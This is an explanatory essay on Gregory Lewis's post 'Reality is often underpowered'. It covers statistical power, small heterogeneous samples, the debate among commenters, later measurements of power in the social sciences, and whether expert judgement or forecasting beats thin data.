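# "Reality is often underpowered": Gregory Lewis on questions that data cannot settle

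## Lewis's argument and the statistics behind it

*Reality is often underpowered* (2019) is an essay by Gregory Lewis about questions that no obtainable data can settle. Lewis posted it on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good. EA had its early successes in global health, where donors can often look up large trials before choosing a charity. Lewis argues that many of EA's other questions, such as why social movements fail, concern cases that are too few and too different for any study to guide decisions as those trials do.

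Lewis worked as a junior doctor and in public health medicine before he moved to Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute to study catastrophic risks from biotechnology. He was acting head of its biosecurity research group by April 2020, when Lempel, Wiblin and Harris (2020) published a long interview with him, *Dr Greg Lewis on COVID-19 and reducing global catastrophic biological risks*.

Lewis begins his argument with two memories of hospital medicine. In a lecture on acute lymphoblastic leukaemia, a childhood blood cancer, he learned that doctors invited a very large share of patients to join randomised trials comparing treatments. Most of these patients did well, so the trials could test whether gentler treatment would spare patients long-term side effects without causing more deaths. Later his team admitted a patient with a cancer so rare that doctors recognise only a handful of cases a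 year worldwide. The world authority on it worked in London and came to see the patient. She told Lewis that treatment was based almost entirely on first principles, plus a few case reports. The outlook was bleak, and she did not know whether the disease was untreatable or a good treatment existed that nobody had found. Lewis says many EA problems are closer to the rare cancer than to the leukaemia.

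### Few units, and very different ones

Statistical power is the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect is real. "Detects" here means that the result passes a significance test, usually one that would raise a false alarm 5% of the time if there were no effect. Researchers conventionally aim for 80% power, and an underpowered study has too little data to detect effects of the size they expect. Because power depends on the size of the effect, a study has no single power, as the Association for Psychological Science's *Powerful Myths* points out. The same trial can have high power for a large effect and very low power for a small one.

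Medicine's standard tool is the randomised controlled trial (RCT), which assigns units to treatment or comparison by chance. This guards against confounders, which are factors other than the intervention that affect the outcome and may differ between the groups. The primer *Causal Inference in Clinical Research* gives the example of bookshelves and gum health. People who own bookshelves may have healthier gums than people who don't, but they may also be wealthier, so the difference should not be credited to the shelves. If a coin flip decides who gets a shelf, wealth no longer affects which group a person is in.

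Lewis argues that the trouble in EA begins with the unit of analysis, the thing whose outcome researchers measure. For a drug, the unit is a patient, and there are millions of them. For many EA questions, it is a company, a state or a whole population. If every country on earth were randomly assigned one of two policies, the trial would have about 200 units. There can be a tenth as many companies relevant to a campaign against caged hens, or regions within one country. These units also differ enormously, almost certainly in ways that affect the outcome. With about 100 units in each arm, chance may well leave the arms unequal on some important confounder. Where wealth, education or size matters far more than the intervention, even roughly balanced arms can differ enough in wealth to produce a gap as large as the one the researchers hoped to see.

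Researchers can match units or adjust for the confounders they suspect, but Lewis expects limited gains from this when nobody has a good model of what drives the outcome. He adds that such methods tend to use up sample size, which is already scarce. He thinks the number of cases also limits quasi-experiments and case studies. Quasi-experiments look for accidental near-randomness in ordinary data, for instance by comparing regions just above and just below a funding cut-off, and they raise their own concerns about hidden causes. Case studies have the further problem of how researchers chose the cases.

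### How much 200 countries can reveal

Lewis gives no calculations, but the textbook formula makes his point easy to check. Liu and Yamamoto (2026), in *How Much Should You Trust Your Power Calculation Results?*, set it out for a trial with two equal arms. Call the total number of units N and the standard deviation of the outcome, its typical spread across units, σ. The difference between the two arms' averages then has a standard error of 2σ/√N. To pass a two-sided 5% test, the observed difference must lie 1.96 standard errors from zero. To pass it four times in five, the true effect must be another 0.84 standard errors larger. The sum is 2.8, so:

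smallest detectable effect ≈ 2.8 × 2σ/√N

With 200 countries, the smallest detectable effect is 0.40σ, enough to move a country from the 50th percentile to about the 66th. With 20 regions, it is 1.25σ, enough to move a region from the 50th percentile to about the 89th, and few policies have an effect that large. The detectable effect shrinks with the square root of the number of units, so halving it to 0.20σ would take 800 countries, more than exist.

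Matt Lerner objected in the comments that Lewis had put too much weight on sample size. Lerner wrote that 200 units is a respectable number for an RCT, particularly when the units are villages or administrative areas, and that a big enough effect will show up even with 20. Lerner also thought that researchers could deal with the remaining risk by demanding a much lower p-value (the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no effect) before believing a small, noisy trial.

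Lerner conceded that high variation between units is a problem, and gave the example of a programme that might raise graduation rates by 1 point, tried across 20 administrative units whose rates vary by 5. If the 5 is a standard deviation in percentage points, the effect is 0.2σ, and a trial with 20 units has about 7% power, barely above the 5% false-positive rate. Power rises to 29% with 200 units, and reaching 80% takes about 785. Lerner's stricter significance threshold, 0.5% instead of 5%, would reduce the power of the 20-unit trial to about 1%.

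Lewis replied that he agreed 200 units, or 20, can be enough in the right context. But he claimed that many EA problems do not offer that context, because the units vary a lot and the intervention explains very little of that variation compared with other factors. Lerner reread the post twice, retracted the objection and wrote that the point "holds up". The exchange improved the argument, because whether there are enough units depends on the size of the effect and the spread between units, and the original post had largely left readers to make that comparison themselves.

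Planners who want to make the comparison need an effect size, and many take it from a pilot study. Liu and Yamamoto show that this works badly, because a small pilot measures the effect so imprecisely that the power calculated from it is biased in an unknown direction and usually too uncertain to be useful in practice. They advise starting instead from the smallest effect that would matter, which suits Lewis's purpose well because it requires no data.

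### Whether chance imbalance is a separate problem

Lewis writes as though unequal arms were a further difficulty on top of small numbers. Statisticians have debated this for decades, and the standard answer is that they are not a separate problem. Senn (2012), in *Seven myths of randomisation in clinical trials*, illustrates this with two dice. Someone rolls a red die out of sight and is about to roll a black one. The chance that they total ten is 1 in 12, the same as before either was rolled. Seeing the red die would change the chance to zero or 1 in 6, but 1 in 12 is correct for a player who hasn't seen it. Unmeasured confounders are like the hidden die. The standard error in the usual analysis of a trial already allows for them to be unequal by chance. Senn notes that the usual calculation would be wrong if researchers somehow knew the arms were balanced.

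Saint-Mont (2015), in *Randomization Does Not Help Much, Comparability Does*, takes the opposite view and calculates how often randomization produces similar arms. For a trait that half the population has, two groups count as comparable if the number of units with the trait differs by no more than a fifth of the group size. With 10 units per arm, random assignment produces comparable groups 74% of the time. With ten independent traits of this kind, the groups are comparable on all ten only about 5% of the time. Increasing the arms to 50 units each raises that to about 70%.

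The arithmetic is right, but the power formula already includes the noise it describes. Suppose national wealth explains three quarters of the variation in some outcome. That variation is part of σ, which is used to calculate the standard error, so treating unequal wealth as a further problem for the trial would count it twice. Lewis's points about variation and imbalance are therefore better read as reasons why σ is large than as extra obstacles.

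If researchers measure wealth and adjust for it in this example, the leftover spread is half of σ, and the smallest effect they can detect with 200 countries drops from 0.40σ to 0.20σ, the same as with 800 countries and no adjustment. If the known factors explain just a quarter of the variation, the smallest detectable effect drops only to 0.34σ. Lewis's pessimism about adjustment therefore depends on his condition that nobody can predict the outcome well. That condition seems fair for the fate of a social movement but doubtful for a country's future income, since past income is a good guide to it.

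Lewis's worry still holds in two respects. In his reply to Lerner, he said he had in mind confounders with heavy tails, where a few units have values far beyond the rest. If all the countries from A to C were randomly assigned to two arms, the arms would tend to have very different average GDP. With such data, the bell-curve approximation behind the 2.8 fails in small samples. Lerner had mentioned a remedy, randomisation inference, which calculates how often random assignment alone would have produced a gap as large as the one observed. This keeps the false-positive rate at its stated level, but it cannot add power that the data lack.

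The other part concerns how far to trust a significant result when power is low. In Lerner's example with 20 units, the true effect is 1 point, but an estimate has to reach about 4.4 points in either direction to be significant. About one in nine significant estimates has the wrong sign, and the rest are more than four times too large. Lewis is right that readers should hesitate to attribute such a result to the intervention, even though the test has worked as designed.

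### Why new data may add little to common sense

Lewis grants that underpowered studies still carry some information, but he doubts whether they teach people anything new. For example, a survey of what made past social movements succeed might firmly establish only findings like "movements grow when members talk to other people about them", while anything novel stays uncertain. He expects this wherever a few factors have large effects and a great many have small ones. People can notice the large effects without data. A modest data set lets them detect slightly smaller effects, which adds perhaps a few more factors, but the rest remain undetectable.

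He illustrates this with a sketched curve without numbers. To add some illustrative numbers, suppose 100 independent factors determine an outcome, and the kth largest factor's share of the variance is proportional to 1/k. The largest factor then accounts for 19% of the variance, the second for half as much as the largest, the third for a third as much, and so on. A factor must account for at least about 7.85/n of the variance to be detected with 80% power in n cases.

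| Cases | Factors within reach | Their share of the variance | Factors within reach after correcting for 100 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 19% | 0 |
| 100 | 2 | 29% | 1 |
| 250 | 6 | 47% | 2 |

The middle columns overstate what the data can show, because they don't correct for multiple testing. Anyone who tests 100 factors at the 5% level should expect up to five false positives, and with 50 cases these could easily outnumber the true finding. The last column applies the simplest correction, dividing the 5% threshold by 100. Detecting the smallest factor would take roughly 4,000 cases even without this correction.

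How discouraging this is depends on what people knew beforehand. If they had already found the two largest factors through common sense, 100 cases add nothing, while 250 cases add four factors and 18% of the variance, which is not trivial. Lewis also describes the distribution in two ways that don't quite agree. In the text, a small number of factors account for most of the variance, but in the caption to his sketch, the largest factors explain a minority of it and the "great bulk" comes from factors too small to detect. His conclusion depends on something close to the caption's more pessimistic version.

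The argument also depends heavily on the assumption that big factors are obvious. Medicine fits this assumption poorly, as Stefan Schubert hinted when he commented that intuition has historically served people better in psychology than in medicine. Where intuition is poor, even a small study may reveal a large effect that everybody had missed.

### Measured power in political science and economics

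Lewis cites no measurements of how much power studies have, but several teams have since measured it in the fields closest to his examples. In *Quantitative Political Science Research is Greatly Underpowered*, Arel-Bundock, Briggs and colleagues (2022) collected 16,649 hypothesis tests from about 2,000 articles, covered by 351 existing meta-analyses. Each meta-analysis pools the estimates on one question. They took each pooled average as the true effect and calculated how likely each test was to detect it. The median test had about 10% power. Only a fifth of tests reached 50%, and about a tenth reached 80%. On average, 131 political methodologists had guessed that 43% would reach 80%. When the team multiplied all the assumed effects by five, a third of the tests still fell short of 50%.

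Those figures may be too pessimistic. Van Zwet, Gelman and Więcek (2026), in *A Statistical Case for Qualified Scientific Optimism*, reanalysed the same political science data along with 15 other collections, about 180,000 studies in all. They estimated how widely the ratio of true effect to standard error varies across a field, rather than assuming one true effect per question. They also corrected for publication bias and gave each study equal weight however many tests it contained. They estimated that 20% of the political science studies reach 80% power, as do 29% of those in a similar economics collection.

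The two teams also differ on how often significant results point the wrong way. Arel-Bundock and colleagues found that 15% of significant estimates had the opposite sign to the pooled average, and that the median estimate among the rest was three times the average. Van Zwet and colleagues estimated that about 99% of significant results in both fields have the correct sign. Much of the gap probably arises because the teams judge the sign against different standards. If a policy helps in one country and harms in another, an accurate estimate from the second will disagree with the average, and only Arel-Bundock and colleagues' method counts that as an error. The 99% figure also assumes unbiased estimates, so it does not account for confounding in studies that did not randomise.

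Wang, Bartoš and colleagues (2026) warn in *The Power of Science* that a pooled average can misrepresent the true effect in each study, because it can mix positive and negative effects and inherit publication bias. They calculated the power of about 748,000 estimates in five disciplines to detect effects of conventional small and medium sizes. The results agreed with those from pooled averages in environmental science and medicine but differed sharply in economics and political science. The team recommends reporting power for the conventional effect sizes routinely, with the pooled method as a complement. Median power to detect medium effects was above 80% in economics, political science and psychology, but for small effects, research in all five disciplines fell substantially short of that level. By the usual convention, a medium effect is 0.5σ and a small one is 0.2σ. A trial of 200 countries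 could comfortably detect the medium effect, while the small effect is the size in Lerner's graduation example.

This evidence directly supports half of Lewis's premise. He supposed that the effects of interest are small beside everything else that affects the outcome, and when effects are small, social scientists do tend to lack power. The studies bear only indirectly on the other half, the shortage of units, because most of the tests they count do not compare whole countries, and a team whose survey experiment lacks power can recruit more people. Arel-Bundock and colleagues suspect that differences in power between topics depend more on the size and stability of the effects than on sample size. But they agree with Lewis about the extreme case, saying that attempts to detect small differences between a limited number of states are probably underpowered. They suggest working out what else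 a theory implies and testing that where data are richer, an option that Lewis does not discuss.

None of this is apparent from the published record. Briggs, Mellon and Arel-Bundock (2026), in *It must be very hard to publish null results*, examined about 100,000 political science articles and found that fewer than 2% of those using statistical methods report only null findings in their abstracts. With power as low as the estimates above, far more studies than that must have produced null results.

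### What Lewis asks of effective altruists

Lewis draws three lessons. First, people planning a case study or a small-sample analysis should ask what the result could be worth. They usually know the limits of such work, he says, but the little information it yields may not justify the effort, and readers (or the researchers themselves) may then give it too much weight. Second, he warns against assuming that experts who haven't applied statistics to their field's central questions have overlooked the idea. They may have had good reasons, in which case an outsider who proposes it looks naive. Finally, where being data-driven gives no great advantage, it is hard to say what edge EA has. It might lie in picking neglected topics or in better incentives, but Lewis wants his readers to distrust claims of a general "EA exceptionalism".

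Lewis still values data. He praises the record of evidence-based medicine and thinks it has considerable gains left to make, for instance by learning from routine clinical practice. He also welcomes the spread of randomised trials in international development, and says researchers who randomise whole villages or districts know the limits of their designs and can use them judiciously. His boldest claim is that a data-driven demonstration of what works will never be possible for "many to most" issues outside areas like global health. He lists no issues to support "most", and the calculations here support "many" more easily.

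Lewis thinks the gap should be filled by the kind of judgement that successful forecasters show when they weigh several loosely relevant precedents. He does not use the Bayesian term "priors" for this, though some of his readers do. He also does not say which causes EA should favour as a result, and the post does not mention the risk from AI.

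## Which small-sample research is still worth doing

Lewis's post won first place and $750 in the Forum's prize for October 2019. Five judges voted, and Gertler wrote in *EA Forum Prize* (2019) that he personally liked the post because its argument applied to many causes, its opening story was memorable, and it suggested ways around the problem it described. The post came 17th and narrowly missed a prize when Forum users later voted on the most useful and important posts from EA's first decade (Lizka, *Results from the First Decade Review*, 2022).

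In the comments, several readers asked which research would still be worth doing if Lewis is right. Some defended close study of a few cases, and one proposed statistical ways to get more information from small samples.

### A few cases in depth, or many in outline

William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped to found EA, thought it would be a mistake to conclude that research is pointless wherever data are scarce, though he did not think Lewis meant this. When MacAskill reads about why social movements collapsed, he is looking for hypotheses rather than a p-value below 0.05. He learned, for example, that Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky spent five years getting "Prospect Theory", their paper on how people choose under risk, into a form that an economics journal would publish. He concluded that people who want to change an academic field should perhaps expect to spend a similar amount of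 time.

MacAskill's other examples were movements that broke up. Infighting damaged the British climate movement before the 2009 Copenhagen summit, and romantic disputes between leaders damaged Objectivism, the movement around the novelist Ayn Rand. He thought these cases were enough reason for anyone looking for easy ways to protect EA from collapse to consider both dangers. He recommended detailed qualitative research for such questions and objected to equating "EA-style analysis" with randomised trials.

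Lewis agreed that a single case can suggest a hypothesis, since it proves that something can happen. But he would usually look at many cases briefly before studying any of them deeply. He argued that for most policy questions, someone who finds a case where X led to Y can probably also find cases of Y without X and of X without Y. For example, some researchers reached a breakthrough much faster than Kahneman and Tversky, and others spent years on a dead end. People who already believe in X are also good at collecting cases that support it.

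Suppose 60 of 100 movements had serious infighting and 40 of those collapsed, as did 27 of the 40 without it. A historian could write 40 accurate accounts of movements that fought internally and then collapsed, but these could mislead readers, because the other movements collapsed about as often.

Lewis therefore said he would learn more from a wide survey showing that quarrelsome movements tend to fail than from a close study of how infighting destroyed one movement similar to EA. He admitted that choosing the cases for a survey is a formidable problem, but he thought a single case usually has a worse problem with external validity, meaning how far a finding in one setting holds in another. He also allowed that some questions may be beyond any research, because large parts of history may be so chaotic that only noise is visible.

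Max Daniel replied that Lewis was treating the list of factors as given. Somebody has to find the factors, work out what each one means, and choose which of the many possible links to test. Daniel thought studying a few cases in depth helps with all of these tasks in ways that studying many cases briefly cannot. The history of Objectivism barely changed his estimate of how often romance between leaders destroys a movement, but it could suggest romance as a factor to consider. He conceded that he knew little about Objectivism and that a five-sentence summary might mention the leaders' affair anyway.

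Lewis had cited the wide reading of superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records in forecasting tournaments, to support his view of judgement. Daniel guessed that more than 10% of what they read is deep studies of single cases, such as biographies or the history of one war. A survey could check this, but it would need to include ordinary forecasters as well, since many avid readers enjoy biographies.

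Daniel and Lewis agree more than their exchange suggests, since Daniel prefers wide surveys once the factors are fixed and Lewis accepts that cases generate hypotheses. They disagree about whether researchers lack good candidate factors or lack evidence about the ones they already have. Infighting, for example, is an obvious candidate that nobody needs a long biography to think of. Daniel also does not mention that studying cases in depth produces more false positives, because researchers must test every factor they add on the same few cases. His argument is therefore stronger for using in-depth study to define factors well and choose which to test than for using it to find more of them.

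### A survey of 53 protest groups

Something close to the survey Lewis wanted had existed since 1975. The sociologist William Gamson compared 53 American protest groups active between 1800 and 1945 and found that successful groups tended to be centralised and bureaucratic, to pursue a single issue and to avoid factional splits. Two teams later reanalysed his data with more advanced methods and again linked factionalism to failure. *The outcomes of social movements* (Giugni, 1994) reviews Gamson's results and the long debate that followed.

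Jack Goldstone reanalysed the same groups and concluded that success depended on national crises and that the groups' organisation and tactics had no effect. Other critics complained that the sample was small and contained many trade unions, and that one group's success might depend on another's. By the rule of thumb used earlier for Lewis's curve, a factor must explain about 15% of the variation in success for a sample of 53 to have an 80% chance of detecting it, so it is not surprising that sociologists could disagree for years about what these groups showed.

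Case studies then changed the question. *Infighting and Insurrection* (Ghaziani and Kretschmer, 2019) points out that Gamson measured conflict only by formal schism, although he wrote about internal disputes of every kind. He thought that few groups escaped internal division and that the successful ones were those that could resolve it. If nearly every movement has infighting, infighting alone cannot explain which ones fail.

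Later researchers distinguished quarrels from splits by studying a few organisations closely. Deborah Balser, for instance, compared four, including Earth First! and the American Federation of Labor, and found that quarrels don't always lead to splits. Organisations can also survive a split, as the National Organization for Women did. It remained prominent after losing conservative members from Ohio over abortion and labour-union members over the Equal Rights Amendment. Within a few years, the Ohio members' new group also supported abortion rights.

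Daniel was right that studying cases in depth can improve the factors a survey counts. It changes MacAskill's lesson, because it suggests that a movement that wants to last should worry less about internal disputes than about lacking a way to settle them. But the case literature also fits Lewis's warning, since infighting ruined some movements and strengthened others. Finding out which outcome is more common, and when, would take another survey with better measures.

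### Tom Beggs's statistical remedies

Tom Beggs, another commenter, argued against an attitude of "RCT or bust" and listed several ways to get more from limited data. He suggested randomising large groups of people within a country when nobody can randomise countries. This works well if the question is about people or districts, but it doesn't answer questions about the whole country. For example, a trial of cash grants in some villages can show what grants do to a village, but not what happens to national prices, wages and politics when a government gives grants to everyone.

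Beggs also recommended multilevel models, which analyse people and the countries they live in together. Bryan and Jenkins (2015) tested such models on simulated data in *Multilevel Modelling of Country Effects*. International surveys often cover thousands of people per country but at most about 30 countries. With so few countries, they found, the models estimate the effects of individual traits reliably, but estimates of country effects are likely to be unreliable, with confidence intervals that are too narrow.

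Suppose differences between countries account for a tenth of the variation in some outcome, and differences between people within countries account for the rest. Increasing the sample from 1,000 to a million people per country shrinks the standard error of a comparison between countries by less than half a percent, while doubling the number of countries shrinks it by 29%.

Before-and-after comparisons do more to address Lewis's point about how much countries vary. Beggs gave the example of measuring smoking in a country before and after an anti-smoking campaign. Comparing each country with itself removes the effect of lasting differences between countries. Beggs thought that confidence should grow as the result repeats in five, ten or fifteen countries. He recognised that people might have cut back anyway, and suggested a comparison with similar countries that had no campaign. That comparison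 is essential because, if smoking is falling everywhere, it will fall in all fifteen countries even if the campaign is useless.

The effects of American gun laws can be hard to detect even with yearly data from 50 states. *Evaluating Methods to Estimate the Effect of State Laws on Firearm Deaths* (Schell, Griffin and Morral, 2018) used simulations to test the statistical models researchers commonly rely on. Most models detected an effect only about 10% of the time when it was equivalent to 1,000 deaths a year if the whole country adopted the law. Several also produced false positives ten times as often as the intended 5%.

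The same work identified a better model, and the team recommended that researchers consider Bayesian methods. Researchers at RAND, the American policy institute that ran the project, then used better-suited methods to compare states that had adopted laws with states that had not, over the six years after each law. Their main finding was that restrictions on firearm use and storage were associated with fewer firearm deaths (*Firearm Use and Storage Restrictions Associated with Reduction in Firearm Deaths*, 2020). This is an association, not a trial result, but it shows that better methods can produce useful evidence from 50 very different states. Lewis's harder cases, such as the collapse of a social movement, lack the yearly counts that helped here because the event usually happens only once.

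Beggs's last suggestion was meta-analysis, which pools the results of several studies. He thought that even five or ten small studies could together give a much better estimate. In Matt Lerner's graduation example, pooling ten trials of 20 districts each would raise power from 7% to 29%, and reaching 80% would take about 40 trials. The studies must also cover different units, because ten analyses of the same 200 countries still contain data on only 200 countries.

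Even a precise estimate of a policy's average effect may be a poor guide to its effect in a new place. If the average effect is 0.2 standard deviations and the true effect varies between places with a standard deviation of the same size, the policy does harm in about one place in six.

Pooling also goes wrong if researchers mainly publish their significant results, because the average is then biased. Analysts often check for this by asking whether smaller studies report larger effects. But *Beyond Publication-Bias Detection* (2026) warns that small and large studies may really differ, for example in the people they study or the strength of the treatment. The more varied the studies are, the harder it is to tell bias from a real difference, and the units in Lewis's problem are varied to begin with.

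### Why significant results from small studies exaggerate

Publication bias does the most damage when power is low, because only exaggerated estimates can then be significant, as in Lerner's example. In a study with 6% power, an estimate has to be about eight times the true effect to be significant. *A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial* (2026) reports a calculation by Andrew Gelman and John Carlin for a study of this kind. The significant estimates were 9.7 times the true effect on average, and 24% had the wrong sign.

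An exaggerated result also makes the next study too small. The guide describes a researcher who finds that a drug reduces the rate of a bad outcome by 35%, and calculates that 500 patients will be enough to confirm it. The true reduction is 8%, so by the usual formula the confirmatory trial would need about 27 times as many patients, or more than 13,000. With 500 it will probably fail, and people will say the finding did not replicate.

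In *Low power and the replication crisis*, Gelman objects to treating a study with 10% power as a gamble with a 10% chance of winning, because "a win is really a loss". He recommends asking how large the effect could plausibly be, even after the study is published. *Hypothesizing an effect size by considering individual variation* (2026) does this for a published finding of a threefold effect on whether women wore red. Many women never wear red or cannot wear it to work, so the effect on them is zero. Even if some women showed the full effect, the average would be smaller than the study's margin of uncertainty. Follow-up studies did not replicate the finding.

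### Whether low power makes a finding less credible

In *With Low Power Comes Low Credibility?*, Lengersdorff and Lamm (2025) argue that low power alone gives readers little reason to ignore a significant result from a small study. Anyone who says that such a result is probably false needs a prior, the probability they gave the hypothesis before seeing the data. Standard significance testing does not assign probabilities to hypotheses, so this criticism has to come from Bayesian statistics, which does. Lengersdorff and Lamm say that in a Bayesian calculation, a significant result from a low-powered test can still be worthwhile evidence.

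The calculation is short. If p is the prior probability that the effect is real, then after a result passes the 5% test:

probability the effect is real = (p × power) / (p × power + (1 − p) × 0.05)

| Power | Probability after a significant result, if it was 50% before | If it was 10% before |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 94% | 64% |
| 50% | 91% | 53% |
| 10% | 67% | 18% |

Lengersdorff and Lamm are convincing about moderately low power, since a drop from 80% to 50% makes little difference to how far a significant result can be trusted if the hypothesis was already plausible. They are less convincing about the questions that concern Lewis. Arel-Bundock and colleagues put the median power in political science at about 10%, and at that level a significant result leaves a lot of doubt about a plausible hypothesis and does not make an unlikely one likely. A very small p-value would be stronger evidence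 than the table shows, because the formula uses only whether the result was significant.

The table also assumes honest reporting. Lengersdorff and Lamm suspect that critics of low power are often really worried about p-hacking (analysing data in many ways until something is significant). They want those critics to say so. In their summary for the Association for Psychological Science, they say they know of no empirical evidence linking a study's power to how often researchers p-hack.

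Schimmack, in *Review of "With Low Power Comes Low Credibility?"*, replies that 20 studies of 40 people are easier to run than one study of 4,000, so small studies make it easier to fish for a significant result. He would judge a finding by the record of its field. If 5 of 100 antibiotic trials are significant, chance alone could explain them, but if 50 are, most of those results are probably real. This is good advice for antibiotics, but a question about whole countries may have only one or two studies, and so no record to consult.

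### When a small trial could change a decision

David Manheim, who had written about the same problem, listed three options for researchers with too little data. They can use qualitative or theory-driven methods. They can report a non-significant estimate, which readers will misread as evidence that the effect is small. Or they can run a Bayesian analysis with several different priors, which will probably leave the answer uncertain but may reduce the uncertainty slightly.

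We can use the Bayesian option to work out how much to learn from a small trial. Suppose a policy is as likely to do harm as good, and its effect is probably within 0.2 standard deviations of zero (the prior is a bell curve with that spread). A trial in 20 regions then finds a significant effect of 1 standard deviation. Because the trial is so noisy, the best estimate afterwards is pulled towards the prior, to only 0.17, which statisticians call shrinkage. The probability that the policy does some good still rises from 50% to 82%. A reader can reasonably trust the direction of the result, as Lengersdorff and Lamm suggest, while rejecting its size, as Gelman advises.

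Planners can do this calculation before they pay for the trial. If the policy is worth its cost whenever the best estimate is above 0.1, the trial has about an 11% chance of changing the decision from no to yes, which may justify a cheap study. If the estimate must be above 0.3, the chance is about one in 8,000, and the money is better spent on something else.

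## Whether judgement does better than thin data

Some decisions have to be made even though no affordable study would change them. Lewis thinks good judgement can help, and cites the record of superforecasters as evidence. He says they often weigh several base rates (how often an outcome occurred in some set of past cases), each only partly relevant. They then adjust for other factors, guessing the size of each adjustment from loosely similar cases.

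Suppose someone asks whether a president facing mass protests will lose office within a year. In that country, a president has a 10% chance of losing office in a typical year, but 40% of presidents who faced mass protests elsewhere lost office within a year. A forecaster can't work out from these figures alone how far to move from 10% towards 40%. Lewis believes forecasters decide this using a large stock of impressions, most of which they cannot put into words. Statistical habits such as breaking a question into parts help, but he thinks the impressions matter more.

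Lewis concedes in a footnote that simple rules, such as adding up a few relevant features of each case, can outperform experts who judge by impression. Where nobody has such a rule, he suspects that expert judgement still beats both chance and inexpert judgement.

### Will Bradshaw's objection

Will Bradshaw replied in the comments that analyses built on intuition and first principles very often fail, and that sounding convincing may not make them more likely to be right. He thought that experts who work this way overrate their explanations at least as much as people who work with data do. Historian friends tell him that their period has too little data for a quantitative model. He has thought, but not said, that the data must then also be too sparse to support any conclusion beyond "this thing happened once".

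A statistician who compares 20 revolts will report a wide margin of error. A historian who reads about the same revolts has no more cases, and leaving out the margin of error does not make the conclusion more certain. Bradshaw also answered Lewis's warning about naive outsiders. He agreed that experts may have good reasons to avoid statistics, but said that a common bad reason is a lack of quantitative skill. Experts without that skill may also fail to see how little their evidence supports.

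Bradshaw now suspects that his rule was too strict, and there is a good case for relaxing it. Judgement can do better than thin data when it draws on evidence that the data leave out. The historian may know, for example, how the army was paid or how revolts went in other centuries, neither of which is in the statistician's table.

The quality of that outside knowledge depends on the field. Stefan Schubert, who had contrasted psychology with medicine, added that common sense improves as it absorbs scientific findings. His example was the distinction between fast and slow thinking ("System 1" and "System 2"), which some circles now take for granted. As common sense improves, judgement becomes more trustworthy and new studies have less to add.

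### How well people forecast social change

In *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (2023), the Forecasting Collaborative, led by the psychologist Igor Grossmann, tested expert judgement on questions about a whole society. It gave 86 teams of social scientists 39 months of data on 12 measures of American life, including life satisfaction, political polarisation and racial bias. Each team chose which measures to forecast and made monthly predictions for the year from May 2020. The Collaborative compared the teams' forecasts with those of 802 members of the public and with three simple methods: the past average, a straight-line trend and a random walk, which projects forward from the latest value using past changes.

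The social scientists reliably beat all three methods on only one measure, and they beat the public on four. In a second round six months later, 120 teams with newer data beat all three methods on five measures. The teams' confidence was unrelated to their accuracy, which supports Bradshaw's suspicion about experts. About half the teams used only intuition or theory, and in the first round only the teams that used the data did better than the public.

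These results fit Lewis's concession, because past data made simple rules available. The pandemic also made the year an unusual one to forecast. But the results are evidence against the idea that training in social science gives people reliable impressions of where a society is heading.

Questions about rare political events are closer to Lewis's problem. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) scored forecasts from 1988 and 1997 about which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers, and forecasts from 1997 about whose borders would change. The forecasters gave probabilities for the next 5, 10 and 25 years. Their Brier score is the average squared gap between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores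 0.25.

On nuclear weapons, specialists did better than other forecasters, scoring 0.034 against 0.057. On borders there was no real difference, with specialists scoring 0.097 and the others 0.092. The nuclear specialists and both groups on borders beat a method that gave every country the average frequency of change. That method had an unfair advantage because it used frequencies nobody could have known in advance. These results are good evidence for Lewis's claim that judgement can beat chance when cases are few.

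However, the study is itself underpowered. Only 13 people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and only India, Pakistan and North Korea changed their nuclear status. The significance test for the specialists' advantage treats 126 combinations of country and period as separate observations, although one country's nuclear test can count in several of them. The p-value therefore makes the advantage look more certain than it is. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge the small samples and see the study mainly as a prompt for further work.

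They also correct a popular reading of Philip Tetlock's 2005 book on expert political judgement. The book found that experts struggled to beat people from other fields and simple extrapolation on topics such as changes of leader. It did not show that experts do no better than chimps throwing darts, though people often cite it as proof of that.

Newer tests suggest that superforecasters do better than the public but not clearly better than experts. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reports scores on ForecastBench, a standard set of forecasting questions, where lower scores are better. Superforecasters' median forecasts scored 0.111 and the public's scored 0.145, and an AI system matched the superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) covers 169 superforecasters and subject experts, who answered 38 questions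 about topics such as climate, pandemics and AI. The two groups were about equally accurate overall.

All these tests score predictions of what will happen, whereas Lewis's examples mostly concern what an intervention would change. Nobody can score judgements about that directly, because nobody sees what would have happened without the intervention. In Tom Beggs's smoking example, a forecaster could correctly predict the fall and still be wrong about its cause. Tetlock and colleagues consider feedback on accuracy critical for turning knowledge into good forecasts, and people who judge the effects of policies get much less of it. The record of superforecasters therefore supports Lewis's view only indirectly.

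### Why weak data leave people disagreeing

Each of David Manheim's three options has a drawback. He noted that readers misread non-significant estimates, and qualitative or theory-driven methods are open to Bradshaw's objection. A Bayesian analysis under several priors shows how much the answer depends on prior beliefs, but Manheim warned that it is hard to explain.

Suppose an optimist expects a policy to raise some outcome by 0.3 standard deviations, while a sceptic expects no effect. Each thinks the truth probably lies within 0.2 of their own guess (both priors are bell curves with that spread). A trial then finds an effect of 0.5. The table shows each person's best estimate after seeing this result, for trials of different sizes.

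| | Optimist | Sceptic | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the trial | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| After a trial in 20 regions | 0.33 | 0.08 | 0.25 |
| After a trial in 200 countries | 0.43 | 0.33 | 0.10 |

A trial with 20 regions is so noisy that both people should give it only a sixth of the weight and their priors the rest. A trial with 200 countries should get two thirds. If the policy is worth its cost whenever the effect is above 0.2, the optimist would still support it after the small trial and the sceptic would still oppose it, and neither would have made a mistake. After the large trial, they would reach the same decision.

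Real disagreements can be even harder to resolve. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), specialists and superforecasters discussed threats to humanity for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments. The specialists were more pessimistic, and neither group changed the other's views much.

### Precise estimates and their resilience

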